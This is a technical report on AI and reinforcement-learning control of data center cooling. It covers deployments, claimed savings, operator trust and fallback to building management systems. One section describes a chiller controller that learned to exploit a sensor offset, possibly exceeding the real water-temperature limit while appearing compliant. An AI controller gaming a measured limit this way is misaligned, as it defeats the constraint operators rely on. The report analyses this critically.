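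The absence of violations is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is too short to show that they are rare. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, seeing none in 2,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 a year, at the 95% confidence level.

To avoid sudden changes, the system sends the average of the policy's latest five outputs, which are produced five minutes apart. If the policy's output jumps to full fan speed and stays there, the fans take another 20 minutes to reach full speed. This delay is reasonable for saving energy but slow for an emergency.

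Zhan and colleagues also compared several methods in a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, running each for six hours at three levels of load. Two other learning methods cut energy use aggressively but let the cold aisle get too warm. Their own method kept the aisle within a stricter 22°C (72°F) limit throughout and was more efficient than the PID and model-predictive controllers. The comparison may be unfair to the model-predictive controller, since one of its main advantages is coordinating many units and this room had only one.

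### Testing in a digital twin

Another way to avoid risky experiments is to train the controller in a simulation. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a physics-based model that includes a building's shape, materials and cooling equipment. The software starts from real past conditions, tries different airflow settings in the simulator and trains a policy on those with the best results. Engineers can also simulate weather and loads that have not occurred yet, which gives the policy some preparation for unusual events and lets Meta use it in a new building with no operating history.

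In a pilot that began in 2021, Meta gave the policy direct control of one setpoint, the amount of air its fans supply. Controlling only one variable limits what the AI can do wrong, but it also limits the savings to fan energy and, in hot or dry weather, water.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes testing every action before using it. The tests run on a digital twin, a computer model of a particular facility that sensor data keep up to date. Many policies are first trained on the twin. During operation, several of them propose actions, and the software simulates each one under current conditions. It replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, then selects the best action. An engineer can review the choice before it is sent to the plant.

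A digital twin of a real data center, adjusted to match historical measurements, predicted total cooling power with an average error of 1.86%. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08% compared with a conventional set of rules. One that also controlled the chilled water temperature saved up to 4.09%. It made the water colder, which increased the chillers' power use but reduced that of the pumps and fans by more.

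These savings occurred in the twin, and nobody has shown that the real plant would achieve them. The average error doesn't invalidate the 4.09% saving, since many errors would affect both controllers equally, but the one-point difference between the two policies is small enough to be doubtful. A more basic problem is that the policies were trained and tested in the same twin. If the twin underestimates how quickly a room heats up at low airflow, training will favor low airflow and testing won't reveal the mistake.

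Researchers are building similar practice environments for other kinds of plant. *LC-Opt* models liquid cooling from the outdoor towers down to groups of servers. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a virtual data center at Penn State that also accounts for electricity prices. These tools help more with designing controllers than with proving that they work. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

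The five systems differ in how they treat limits, and their savings are percentages of different things:

| System | How it treats limits | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Discards actions likely to break them | 9% and 13% of chiller plant energy |
| Lazic and colleagues | Plans to keep readings near their targets | About 9% of server-floor cooling cost (estimate) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Penalizes high temperatures during training | 14% to 21% of air-cooling unit energy, relative to server energy |
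| Meta | Trains in a simulator to stay within them | 20% of supply fan energy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulates each action and corrects unsafe ones | Up to 4.09% of cooling energy, in simulation |

### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

The trade press often says that Google's system uses reinforcement learning. Data Centre Magazine (2026), for example, writes that Google's models learn control strategies this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is not simply predictive control, in which software predicts the results of different settings and picks the best.

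Two patent documents from the people who built the system provide some evidence. One of them, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), describes networks that predict PUE and screen out settings that would break a limit, as in Google's 2016 advisory system. The software can rank the remaining settings either by penalizing uncertainty or by favoring it to explore, and it can retrain on the results. This approach is very close to BCOOLER. However, the patent did not have to specify which of these options Google used in practice.

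The patent application *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao and Gamble, 2022) mentions reinforcement learning only as an example of how one might train the model. Patent applications commonly list alternatives to broaden their claims, so this doesn't settle the question either.

Much of the disagreement over whether BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning is about definitions. In many textbook methods, software learns the long-term value of an action using its own estimates of the value of later actions. BCOOLER instead learns from measured results over 15 minutes and then searches for the best action, which closely resembles ordinary prediction. Luo and colleagues call it reinforcement learning because it also explores, learns from the results of its own actions and improves its behavior every day. Lazic and colleagues even apply the term to their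 model-predictive controller.

Google's system probably meets this broader definition. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, say the core algorithms are similar, which is better evidence than either patent. For a plant operator, the definition matters less than whether the AI deliberately tries uncertain settings on live equipment. Google has not said publicly whether its controller still does that.

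### What the safeguards miss

Every method described here relies on sensors, and a faulty one can mislead the controller without causing any visible uncertainty. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F (7°C), as measured by a sensor in the shared pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the shared sensor, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the shared sensor read 43°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which raised the shared reading to the 45°F limit and saved energy.

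Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which it was if the shared sensor was accurate. If the sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was actually at 47°F and the AI had learned to exceed the limit. The ensemble could not have revealed this because all ten networks learned from the same sensor's data.

Repairing a sensor can also make the networks' predictions wrong. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F will now produce water at 47°F, but the networks may still predict 45°F. Daily retraining takes more than a day to correct this, because each day adds only about 300 examples to the thousands from before the repair.

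Ensembles are meant to detect conditions that are missing from the training data, and they often do. But networks trained on the same narrow data can share a mistake. For example, Luo and colleagues' early networks ignored the number of chillers, so they could all have predicted that switching one off was harmless. Few plants have records of events such as a heat wave during a pump failure. A simulator can supply examples, but only of failures that engineers thought to include, and only as accurately as the model represents them.

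The plant also changes, slowly as machines get dirty and suddenly when someone cleans or replaces them. During the trials, engineers changed the software that turned the AI's settings into equipment commands several times, so the same setting could have a different effect from week to week. Zhan and colleagues plan to retrain their controller every few months, which may be enough for slow wear but not for a sudden change. Zhang and colleagues' twin updates continuously from sensor data and could adapt faster. If a pump is replaced with a weaker one, though, the twin may classify an action as safe based on the old pump's capacity until it has adapted, even if the new pump can't deliver enough water.

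## How widely is autonomous cooling control used, and how much energy does it save?

Nobody publishes a count of the data centers under direct AI control, but the evidence suggests they are a minority. Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centers still used local PID controllers that staff tuned by hand. Smolaks (2025) reports in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* that operators are adopting AI slowly. Some of the most advanced pilots are at cloud companies and colocation companies, which rent data center space to others. Both can repeat a successful project across many sites.

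### Commercial and in-house systems

Vigilent, a US software company, has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, ten years before Google announced direct control. Wireless sensors measure temperatures around the server hall, and Vigilent's software learns how strongly each air-cooling unit affects each area and adjusts the units itself. Siemens sells the same technology as White Space Cooling Optimization ("white space" is the trade's term for a server hall).

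Siemens' *Optimize data center cooling with AI* reports more than 500 installations. Siemens' *White Space Cooling Optimization (WSCO) is powered by Vigilent* reports over 1,000 Vigilent deployments in 27 countries. These are the largest totals any vendor in this market gives, but the two counts overlap and Vigilent also works in telephone exchanges and other buildings, so the number of data centers is unknown.

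Jim Gao, who started Google's work on AI cooling, co-founded Phaidra in 2019. Its software sends setpoints to a site's existing controls without waiting for approval. Phaidra has announced many partnerships, but few come with evidence of a working system. The clearest evidence is for the cloud company CoreWeave, where Phaidra (2026) reports live tests and a rollout in progress. Phaidra's *News & announcements* also lists a 2024 agreement to deploy the software in Singapore with ST Telemedia, a pilot with Khazna in the United Arab Emirates (February 2026), a plan to build the software into InfraPartners' prefabricated data centers (August 2026), and a partnership with Aligned Data Centers (September 2026). Phaidra gives no results or site counts for these four, so public evidence doesn't yet show that they are working deployments.

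Etalytics, a German company, sells software that can control cooling equipment directly or advise operators on running it. The software covers chillers, pumps and dry coolers, which reject heat outdoors without evaporating water. Operators have described two sites in some detail, an NTT data center in Bonn, covered in NTT DATA's *AI in action*, and Equinix's FR6 in Frankfurt. Equinix intended to extend the software to nearly all its Frankfurt data centers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix uses AI to increase energy efficiency at Frankfurt DC by 9%*. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) still refers to the company's machine learning projects as "initial forays".

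Airedale, which makes cooling equipment, uses AI for a narrower task. Its *Cooling AI* describes software that predicts a hall's air pressure and temperature a minute ahead and makes small adjustments to the PID controllers of the fan walls, large banks of fans that supply the hall with air. Airedale reports one pilot, which it calls live, though it also says the testing took place during commissioning, before the hall was in normal operation.

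Some large companies have built their own systems. Meta's controller sets the airflow in buildings that use outside air for cooling. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the company has extended it to its air-cooled data centers and no longer considers it an experiment, but doesn't say how many sites use it. Meta's own accounts, which are the better evidence, mention only airflow, although Talib's *The intelligent loop* (2025) says Meta's AI adjusts water temperature and coordinates chillers and pumps. Talib also reports pilots at Microsoft and a working system at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre.

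By March 31, 2026, Alibaba had an "intelligent O&M algorithm" (operations and maintenance) in 24 of its self-built data centers, according to Alibaba Group's *Green cloud computing*. Alibaba doesn't say whether the algorithm controls cooling equipment or advises staff. Huawei's iCooling@AI uses an algorithm that searches for the best settings and sends them to the cooling plant's control system, according to the company's 2018 announcement, *Huawei Releases the iCooling@AI Solution*, carried by Mining Weekly.

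| System | Role | Equipment | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilent and Siemens | Direct control | Air-cooling units in server halls | Over 1,000 and over 500 installations, overlapping and not all in data centers |
| Phaidra | Direct control | Cooling plants and liquid-cooling units | Live tests and a rollout at CoreWeave, no site count |
| Etalytics | Advisory or direct control | Chillers, pumps and dry coolers | Two data centers in Germany |
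| Airedale | Adjusts existing PID control | Fan walls | One pilot |
| Meta | Direct control | Supply fans | Air-cooled data centers, no count |
| Alibaba Group | Not stated | Not stated | 24 data centers |
| Huawei | Direct control | Cooling plant | Two named data centers |

### How a site comes under AI control

The work starts with the sensors. Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024) describes the process through the diary of a fictional operator, based on the company's conversations with people in the industry. The operator believes the site's data are in good shape, then finds badly calibrated sensors, unlabeled records and no separate power meters for the chillers. Talib recommends temperature, pressure and flow sensors every five to ten racks, which adds to the cost and gives staff more devices to maintain.

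The AI also needs permission to write setpoints to the BMS, which can require changes to the controls. In its sales presentation *AI Copilot for Next-Level Industrial Energy Intelligence* (2024), etalytics promises that customers need no on-site modifications because it uses their existing sensors. At Bonn, however, NTT's contractors had to adapt the chiller control software.

Next, engineers build and test the model away from the plant. At Bonn, Etalytics trained a digital twin on historical data and included equations for the physics of the pumps, chillers and heat exchangers. The twin can simulate a full year of operation in five-minute steps, so the engineers could see what the AI would do in January and July before connecting it to the plant.

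Many vendors then have the AI monitor the plant before it controls anything. In what Airedale calls shadow mode, the software makes predictions from live data, and engineers compare them with what happens. The equivalent stage at Etalytics is an advisory mode, in which staff see the recommended settings on a screen and can enter them by hand.

Shadow mode is a good test of how well the AI predicts the plant's behavior under its existing rules. It is a much weaker test of the AI's own choices, because operators don't apply the settings it recommends and so can't observe their effects. The early networks of Luo and colleagues, whose predictions did not depend on the settings, could easily have passed a test in shadow mode.

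When the AI takes control, it starts with tight limits. If a colocation customer's contract allows air up to 27°C (81°F), the operator might hold the AI to 25°C (77°F) at first. Phaidra describes keeping such limits for the first few months and then loosening them. In Phaidra's fictional example, the operator notices that the AI soon runs close to its limits, because the most efficient settings are often there. Widening the limits therefore almost immediately changes how the plant runs, and it takes the AI into conditions where it has less data.

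Etalytics schedules about three months to reach autonomous control. A new building has no operating history, so Phaidra proposes training on several weeks of data from commissioning, when engineers run the equipment through a wide range of conditions. Phaidra expects an AI trained this way to need fewer constraints. That seems optimistic, since a few weeks cannot include both summer and winter.

### Comparing the savings

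In Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the organization warns that published savings are not always comparable and may say little about what another operator would save. The main figures show why:

| Site or product | Equipment | Reported saving | Baseline | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, several sites | Cooling plants | About 30% of energy per ton of cooling | The plants' own history | About nine months | Google |
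| Two commercial buildings | Chiller plants | 9% and 13% | Well-tuned fixed rules, on alternate days | Three months each | Luo and colleagues |
| Two server rooms in China | Air-cooling units | 14% to 21%, relative to server energy | Earlier controls, in another season | One to two days with all units | Zhan and colleagues |
| Singapore supercomputing center | Chillers and cooling towers | 11% to 15% of cost | Existing controls | Not stated | Talib |
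| NTT, Bonn | Chillers | 19.1% | Previous fixed controls | First few months | NTT DATA |
| Equinix FR6, Frankfurt | Cooling equipment in the project | 49.3%, also reported as 9% | Previous controls | Annual estimate | etalytics, Data Center Dynamics |
| Siemens installations | Server-hall cooling | 40% on average | Not stated | Not stated | Siemens |
| Meta pilot | Supply fans | 20%, plus 4% less water | BMS airflow setpoint | About two years | Meta |
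| Airedale pilot | Fan walls | Up to 5% | Existing controls | Part of commissioning | Airedale |

The Frankfurt project's two percentages, 49.3% and 9%, describe the same saving of about 900 megawatt-hours a year, measured against different totals. The first is a share of roughly 1,800 megawatt-hours, which seems to cover only the machines that the software controls. The second is a share of 10,000 megawatt-hours, which probably covers the whole site.

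Siemens' claimed 40% saving is plausible as a share of cooling energy. The company also claims a PUE improvement of 5% to 10%, which would be a reduction of 0.075 to 0.15 at a site with a PUE of 1.5. A 40% cut in cooling energy would produce that reduction if cooling contributed about 0.19 to 0.38 to the site's PUE.

Siemens's claim that Greenergy, an Estonian data center company, cut the power consumption of its entire facility by up to 40% is harder to believe. Even eliminating all overhead would save that much only if the facility's PUE had been at least 1.67. Siemens describes the building as one of the most efficient in the Baltics, so the figure more likely refers to cooling power alone.

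Huawei claims that iCooling@AI reduces PUE by 8% to 15%. At a data center with a PUE of 1.5, that would mean removing 24% to 45% of all overhead, including electrical losses that a cooling controller can't affect. Data Center Dynamics' *Smart cooling hits streets* reports that an early customer, China Mobile's Zhongwei data center, saved only 3.2% of its energy, a little over 400,000 kilowatt-hours, in the first phase of field tests. The company expected savings to grow as the computing load increased. Huawei says its own data center in Langfang saves 27.64 million kilowatt-hours a year, but it is hard to judge the controller from that figure without the site's total consumption.

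The length of the measurement period matters because savings change with the weather. NTT DATA measured its 19.1% savings only at the outdoor temperatures of the first few months. The company expects no significant change over a full year, but also says annual savings could reach 25%. Some published figures, such as the 25% that Tkacik reports from Penn State's virtual data center, come only from simulations.

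The savings may depend most on how efficiently the plant ran beforehand. Suppose two identical cooling plants could each run on 300 kilowatts, but the first, which has careful operators, uses 330 and the second uses 500. A controller that brings both down to 300 saves 9% at the first and 40% at the second, even though it performs equally well at both.

Many cooling plants waste energy because overcooling is the easy way to prevent overheating. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* cites air temperatures set for worst-case conditions and fans that run fast regardless of server load. Older design standards also lead to overcooling, according to Mission Critical's *Data Center IoT-Based Thermal Optimization*, a case study of a Vigilent pilot in New York State. Even FR6, which Etalytics considered efficient before the project, produced more cooling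 than it needed as a precaution against exceptionally hot weather, dotmagazine (2021) reported.

Vigilent's *Global Colocation Company* describes an extreme case in which the software cut power use by 279 kilowatts within hours at a 1-megawatt facility with 250 temperature sensors. The software had little time to learn anything subtle, so most of the saving probably came from slowing or stopping unneeded fans. An interviewee in Data Center Knowledge's *Not Just for Google* says inefficient cooling systems offer "the biggest bang for the buck".

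An engineer could capture part of this saving without AI by retuning the fixed rules. The fairest test therefore compares AI control with recently tuned rules. The trials by Luo and colleagues did this, so they are the best available guide for a well-run chiller plant, though neither site was a data center. If cooling adds 0.3 to the PUE of an average site, a 10% saving on cooling would cut the site's total electricity use by about 2%. That would save a large site a lot of money, but it is much less than the advertised 40%.

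### What operators would allow

The Uptime Institute's annual survey measures trust in AI rather than use of it. In 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked 613 operators which decisions they would leave to an AI adequately trained on historical data.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Setting parameters, such as cooling setpoints, within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
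| Making configuration changes to equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

The changes in the two control categories are too small to show a trend. Even with random samples of this size, chance alone could move the setpoint figure by about five points and the configuration figure by about four. The ranking of the categories is much more reliable. In both years, operators were about twice as willing to let AI analyze data as to let it choose a setpoint.

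The survey didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that opinions about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. They also found that the share of operators who expect AI to reduce human error fell from 51% to 40% in a year. Companies that have used these systems rarely publish their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage, so other operators have little information besides vendors' claims.

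Many AI products for data center cooling are available. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data center vendors and service providers said they offered AI features. Of those asked what the features support, 40% named cooling optimization.

Smolaks lists the objections operators commonly raise, starting with loss of control. Etalytics answers that customers decide which settings its software may change and can shut it off at any time. Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage and that its fail-safes provide full cooling if the AI has a problem. The no-outage claim is strong given how many years it covers, but it comes from the company itself, and a hall can get too warm for a while without an outage.

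Another complaint is that operators can't see why the AI acts as it does. Airedale displays a confidence score with its predictions. Staff can use the score to judge how familiar the situation is to the software, but it doesn't explain the decision. Talib wants vendors to show which readings led to each action, and expects operators who don't get this information to limit the AI to giving advice or turn it off.

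Phaidra's weakest answer is on accountability. Its fictional operator acknowledges the worry about who will be responsible for an AI's errors and responds that people make mistakes too. That is true, but it doesn't settle who pays if the AI violates a customer's temperature guarantee.

Etalytics and Airedale both address data security by running their software on site. Data quality is a harder problem. On average, more than 90% of the operators in the 2026 survey were very or mostly confident in their operational data, yet about three in four vendors say at least some customers hesitate to deploy AI because of poor data. The disagreement may arise because people trust their sensors until they have a reason to check them, as the fictional operator's discovery during onboarding suggests.

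Operators also worry that staff will learn less. Phaidra argues that AI frees staff from repetitive work and, because it is trained on the plant's records, preserves the methods of experienced colleagues who retire. Those records contain the settings people chose but not their reasons, and a new technician can't learn from them how to start a chiller by hand.

The last common objection is that generative models hallucinate, meaning they produce confident but false answers. This problem applies mainly to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Talib wrote in August 2025 that data centers were not using language models to control chilled water. The controllers they did use don't invent text, but they can still produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

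Smolaks expects operators to prefer analysis and advice to direct control in the short term. Advice saves less energy, but it lets staff judge the AI's decisions before they let it control the cooling.

### Beyond air and chilled water

Liquid cooling control is the most developed extension. When an AI training job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A PID controller reacts only after the coolant warms up, which Phaidra says takes three to five minutes. In the meantime, the processors may slow down to avoid overheating.

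Phaidra's software monitors the racks' power draw, which rises before the coolant temperature does, and sends a new setpoint to the coolant distribution unit in under ten seconds. In live tests on NVIDIA systems, including some at CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoot by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. A spike of 4°C (7°F) above target would shrink to 1°C (2°F) or less.

Phaidra does not report an energy saving from these tests. The saving would come later, if operators used the steadier temperatures to run warmer water, which would reduce the load on their chillers. Operators currently overcool partly as a buffer against sudden spikes. Warmer water would reduce that buffer, which also gives staff time to respond when a pump fails.

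Power management is at an earlier stage. In May, NVIDIA (2026) announced DSX MaxLPS, software meant to get more computing from a fixed supply of electricity. It names CoreWeave, Lambda and Phaidra among the companies deploying the software. A related product, DSX Flex, adjusts a data center's power use in response to signals from the electricity grid. Pipeline describes a pilot of several megawatts with the software company Emerald AI and the utility Silicon Valley Power. On December 1, 2026, Phaidra announced support for both products, but this doesn't show that a site is using them together.

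Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* says DSX Flex connects to energy resources, which could include batteries. We found no public account of a learning controller that manages a working data center's backup batteries.

Language models have entered facility software mainly as assistants. Phaidra launched one called Prism in March 2026. It helps staff identify, prioritize and troubleshoot problems, while separate specialized agents do the optimization, according to the description of Singh and Levstik's (2026) talk *Semantic Blindness*. The talk's subtitle, "500,000 Sensors Confused an LLM", suggests how hard it is to use language models with facility data. Equinix hopes to go further and have its agents communicate directly with its suppliers' agents, but says the companies must first find a way to trust one another's agents.

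An assistant that diagnoses a fault still leaves the repair to a person. In September 2025, Smolaks knew of no product that could reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment automatically, because the software would have to account for the site's physical layout.

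## What takes over when the AI controller fails or loses its connection?

When an AI controller stops working, the BMS normally takes over with its fixed sequence of operations. To take over without staff, the BMS has to detect that the AI has stopped, determine how long to wait, and change the settings without disturbing the machines.

### Detecting the loss

In steady conditions the AI may send the same setpoints for an hour, so unchanged setpoints don't show whether it is still working. Engineers therefore add a heartbeat, a small message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is running and connected. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, for contractors who connect a BMS to NVIDIA's software, specifies that the AI and the BMS each send a timestamp every 10 seconds.

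Each side can also send back the other's timestamp. This optional echo reveals faults that affect only one direction. If the plant's readings stop reaching the AI while the AI's messages still reach the BMS, the heartbeat looks normal even though the AI is working from old data. The BMS can detect this fault because the echo of its own timestamp is missing.

The timeout is how long the BMS waits after the last heartbeat before it stops relying on the AI. NVIDIA's checklist requires a timeout but doesn't set its length. The messaging system can lose individual messages, so a BMS that reacted to one missed heartbeat would stop relying on the AI needlessly. A ten-minute timeout would avoid that, but the plant could run for those ten minutes on settings that no longer suit the load.

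A heartbeat doesn't show that the AI's setpoints are sensible or even new. The program that sends it may keep running after the program that calculates setpoints has frozen. The BMS can catch some of these cases by checking the age of the last calculation. NVIDIA also recommends minimum and maximum values for each setpoint and a limit on how fast it can change. In the guide, everything the AI sends is a request that the BMS may refuse.

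### One lost connection, minute by minute

As an example with invented figures, suppose a cloud-based AI is keeping a plant's chilled water at 60°F (16°C) with two chillers, while the old rules would keep it at 55°F (13°C). The building management system (BMS) has a 60-second timeout and changes the setpoint by at most 0.5°F (0.3°C) per minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The AI sends its regular five-minute update, which keeps the water at 60°F. |
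| 2:01 | A digger cuts the site's internet cable just after a heartbeat arrives. The BMS holds the last setpoints. |
| 2:02 | The timeout expires. The BMS stops accepting AI commands, raises an alarm and starts its own rules from the current 60°F. |
| 2:07 | The setpoint is down to 57.5°F (14°C). The two chillers are near full capacity because they have to cool the water in the pipes as well as remove the servers' heat. |
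| 2:12 | The setpoint reaches 55°F. |
| 2:22 | The chillers have been near full capacity for fifteen minutes, so the rules start a third. |
| 2:40 | The connection returns and heartbeats resume. The BMS keeps control. |
| 3:30 | An operator checks the plant and lets the AI back in. |

Holding the last setpoints makes sense for the first minute, since the connection may return quickly, but it is a poor plan for a long outage. MacTrast (2025) reported that when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, one customer's water-cooled Eight Sleep bed stayed locked at nine degrees above room temperature because it had no offline mode. A data center that held its last setpoints indefinitely could end up with cooling water that is too warm for a hot afternoon.

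The gradual transfer prevents the setpoint from jumping 5°F at once, which would push both chillers toward full power together. PID controllers need extra care because they respond partly to accumulated error. If an idle controller keeps adding up errors while the AI is in control, its first command could be extreme. Engineers usually make the idle controller track the live setting so that it starts from there. Phaidra calls the result a "bumpless transfer" and uses it for lost connections and for manual changes that fall outside the AI's constraints.

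If the hall is already overheating, the BMS needs a rule that skips the ramp and goes directly to maximum cooling. Vigilent's fail-safes also use full cooling, according to Smolaks. This wastes energy, but it means the BMS doesn't have to calculate how much cooling the hall needs.

The AI should also resume control slowly. If the connection dropped and came back every few minutes, returning control automatically would keep switching the plant between two sets of settings. One safeguard in NVIDIA's guide is a "ready" signal that the AI sends before the BMS starts using its setpoints.

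### Where the AI runs

An AI in a remote cloud, like the one Google described in 2018, can serve many sites, and its engineers can update it centrally. But it needs a working connection, and using a private line doesn't remove the risk of losing it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a fault lasting almost six hours, from September 30 to October 1, in which some gateways for ExpressRoute, its private connection service, could not retrieve their configuration.

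Central updates can spread a fault to every site at once. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) traced a large outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of one file, which its systems then distributed. A bad update to a cooling AI could spread the same way, and every site would have to switch to its fallback controls at the same time.

An AI that runs on a server at the site, as etalytics and Airedale offer, keeps working when the internet fails, but the server needs power and cooling from the building it helps control. If its hall overheats, the server may shut down just when the plant has a problem. The server should have its own backup power, and the BMS should run on separate hardware.

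In a third design, the AI only adjusts the limits within which local controllers work. It might allow water temperatures between 56°F and 61°F (13°C and 16°C), and the local controller would set the exact value based on its own readings. If the AI fails or loses its connection, no handover is needed. But limits chosen for a cool night could still apply the next afternoon, so each set needs an expiry time and conservative limits to replace it. This design probably saves less energy, because the AI doesn't coordinate the machines directly.

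| Failure | AI in a remote cloud | AI on a site server | AI that adjusts limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost internet or cloud service | BMS rules take over | AI keeps running | If the AI is remote, local controllers keep the last limits until they expire |
| Crashed AI software | BMS rules take over | BMS rules take over | Local controllers keep the last limits until they expire |
| AI command outside a fixed limit | BMS refuses it | BMS refuses it | BMS refuses it |
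| Failed site server | AI keeps running | BMS rules take over | Depends on where the AI runs |
| Wrong sensor that every layer uses | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Failed BMS | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if local controllers can run without it |
| Broken chiller or pump | Needs spare equipment | Needs spare equipment | Needs spare equipment |

A simplified copy of the AI controller could serve as the fallback instead of the old rules. *LC-Opt*, the simulated liquid-cooling plant, includes a method for training decision trees, which are chains of simple tests, to imitate a learned controller. The method is meant to make the controller's decisions easier to understand, but a small tree could also run on a basic site controller and might waste less energy than the old rules when the AI is unavailable.

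### Failures that fallback does not fix

If a temperature sensor is faulty, the fixed rules act on the same wrong reading as the AI, so handing control to them doesn't help. One simple check is to compare two sensors when only one chiller is running. The chiller's outlet sensor and the sensor in the shared chilled water pipe then measure nearly the same water, so their readings should almost match. Luo and colleagues found that they sometimes did not. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but identifying the faulty one usually takes a third.

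A failed building management system (BMS) is more serious because it removes both the AI's connection to the machines and the rules that should take over from the AI. Stein and Gill (2018), engineers at a cooling design firm, write that in their experience poor controls cause more major data center cooling failures than broken mechanical equipment. They don't give a count, but the design they describe shows how this can happen. One central controller often sets the fan speed for all the air handlers in a hall, and it may also start and stop them.

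The two common protections are a second central controller that stands by to replace the first, and safe settings that each air handler keeps for itself and uses when central commands stop. I-ACS, a controls company, describes the second method, in which the fans keep running on a backup signal, the dampers move to set positions, and engineers can make adjustments at the equipment. Stein and Gill warn that a standby controller can make a plant less reliable, since it adds complexity and parts that can fail. They say many data centers use both methods, with standby controllers for the central plant and independent settings for the air handlers.

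If a broken pump caused the handover, the BMS can start a spare. If there is no spare, someone has to reduce the computing load or repair the pump.

When the rules take over, the plant may also be in a state they weren't written for. In the example above, the third chiller started twenty minutes after the timeout because the engineers who wrote the fifteen-minute rule didn't expect the water to start at 60°F. Such delays matter more with liquid cooling. An operator may have raised the water temperature because software like Phaidra's reacts quickly to jumps in computing load. If that software stops, the slower PID controllers have to handle those jumps with warmer water and a smaller safety margin.

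A site may also lack the power to return to its old cooling rules if it has used the electricity its AI saved to run more servers. Phaidra's fictional operator describes fitting more computing into some locations because cooling now needs less electricity. Suppose a site has a 10-megawatt supply, and its old rules need 2 megawatts to cool 8 megawatts of servers. AI control cuts the cooling to 1.6 megawatts, and the operator adds 0.3 megawatts of servers. If the old rules take over at full load, the site will need almost 10.4 megawatts, more than its supply. Talib asks whether AI should be essential to the plant or the plant should be able to run safely, though less efficiently, without it. An operator who uses the saved power for more servers has made the AI essential, perhaps without realizing it.

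### Rules that seldom run

Fixed rules become outdated when the plant changes and nobody updates them. Phaidra presents this as a reason to use AI, because operators typically leave a sequence of operations alone for years between reviews. It is also a weakness of the fallback, because an outdated rule could go unnoticed under AI control until the connection fails. When fixed rules ran the plant, staff would soon notice one that no longer suited a new pump.

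The trials by Luo and colleagues happened to avoid this problem because the newly tuned rules ran each plant every other day, so any serious faults in them would probably have shown up. A commercial site that used its AI every day would have no such evidence about its rules.

Operators can partly test the fallback by scheduling regular days on the fixed rules. If AI control saves 10% of cooling energy, running the rules one day in thirty loses savings equal to about 0.3% of cooling energy. Monthly tests would also cover every season, including hot weather, when the plant has the least spare capacity under the rules. The first few hours of each test are the most informative because they show how the rules handle a plant that is still in the state the AI was running it in.

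Turning off the AI with its button tests the handover but not the heartbeat and timeout. To test those too, staff have to disconnect the network cable. They should preferably do this for the first time on a mild day, with people ready at the equipment. A digital twin can test cases too risky for the live plant, such as losing the AI and a chiller together. The twin must run the rules programmed in the BMS, which may differ from those in the design documents.

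### When the repair tools fail too

Sometimes the tools people need to repair a system depend on that system, a problem engineers call circular dependence. On October 4, 2021, it prolonged an outage that disconnected all of Facebook's (now Meta's) data centers from the internet.

Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a command issued during routine maintenance of the network that links its data centers. The command was supposed to check the network's capacity but took down every connection. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. When the company's DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, lost contact with the data centers, they registered this as a fault of their own and made themselves unreachable from the internet.

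Without DNS, many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages stopped working. The separate network for emergency access was down too. Facebook sent engineers to the data centers, where physical security delayed the repair. After the network returned, staff had to restore services gradually because power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Drills in which Facebook took whole regions offline had prepared staff to restore services, though none had simulated losing the entire network.

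A cooling team could get stuck in the same way, though Facebook doesn't mention any cooling problems. An engineer at home may need a cloud login to reach the BMS, and the emergency procedures may be in an online folder. During the October 2025 Amazon outage, according to TechTarget, shared login and monitoring services became single points of failure even for customers using several regions. Local accounts and printed procedures would still work, and they cost little.

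Building systems have had smaller versions of this problem. During the same outage, customers of the thermostat company ecobee could not manage their smart-building subscriptions, according to status updates reposted by Pingoru (2025). The updates don't mention any loss of heating or cooling. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that many websites could not move away from Cloudflare's services during that company's outage a month later. BeyondMachines lists visitor access systems at nuclear facilities among the services affected by the Cloudflare outage.

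Door systems can keep working offline. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Quelling Security Customers’ Internet Outage Fears*, the founder of the access-control company Brivo explains that an on-site controller can lock and unlock doors using a stored list of people allowed in, although changes to the list normally have to wait for the connection. Regular technicians could therefore get into a data center during an outage, but a chiller contractor called in that night might not be on the list.

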